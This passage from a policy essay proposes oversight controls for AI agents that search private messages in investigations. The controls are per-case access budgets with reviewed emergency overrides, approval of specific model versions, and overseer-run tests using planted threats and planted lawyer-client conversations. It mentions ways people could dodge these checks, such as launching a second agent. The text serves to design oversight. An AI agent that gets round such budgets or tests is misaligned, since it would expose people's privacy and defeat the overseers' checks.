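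One control is a *budget* that limits how many people's messages the agent may open without approval. The limit might be 20, after which an officer has to approve each further group. Limiting the number of searches would work less well, since one broad search can expose more people than a hundred narrow ones. The budget should cover the whole case, or detectives could get round it by starting another agent. Because the twenty-first person might be in danger, investigators should be able to override the limit in an emergency, provided someone outside the investigation reviews the override the next day.

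Another proposal is for judges or overseers to approve the model as well as the case. At present they mostly examine the crime and the people concerned. Wetzling quotes an official of Germany's Control Council who complained that the law set no framework for the search methods the BND could use on stored metadata. An approval could name the version of the agent, the data and tools it may use, and its error rates on similar material. A replacement version would then need new tests, though not necessarily a new warrant for every case. This would slow updates, and a force might have to spend weeks using a model that misses more threats than its replacement.

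*Testing on known answers* matters most because it can supply those error rates. Testers could hide 100 invented threats among real messages and count how many the agent finds. If it finds 90, its true recall on messages of that kind probably lies between about 83% and 94%. They could also plant a conversation between a lawyer and a client to see whether the agent opens it. The planted messages must never reach a case file, so testers should work on a copy of the data. The main weakness is that invented threats resemble what the testers imagine, so a model might do well on them but miss the slang of a previously unknown gang. Adding real messages from closed cases would help.

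An overseer should run these tests itself, since an agency that wants to use a model has an incentive to choose easy examples. The British commissioner and the Dutch CTIVD have at least some of the technical staff needed. Germany's Control Council would probably have to hire engineers first.
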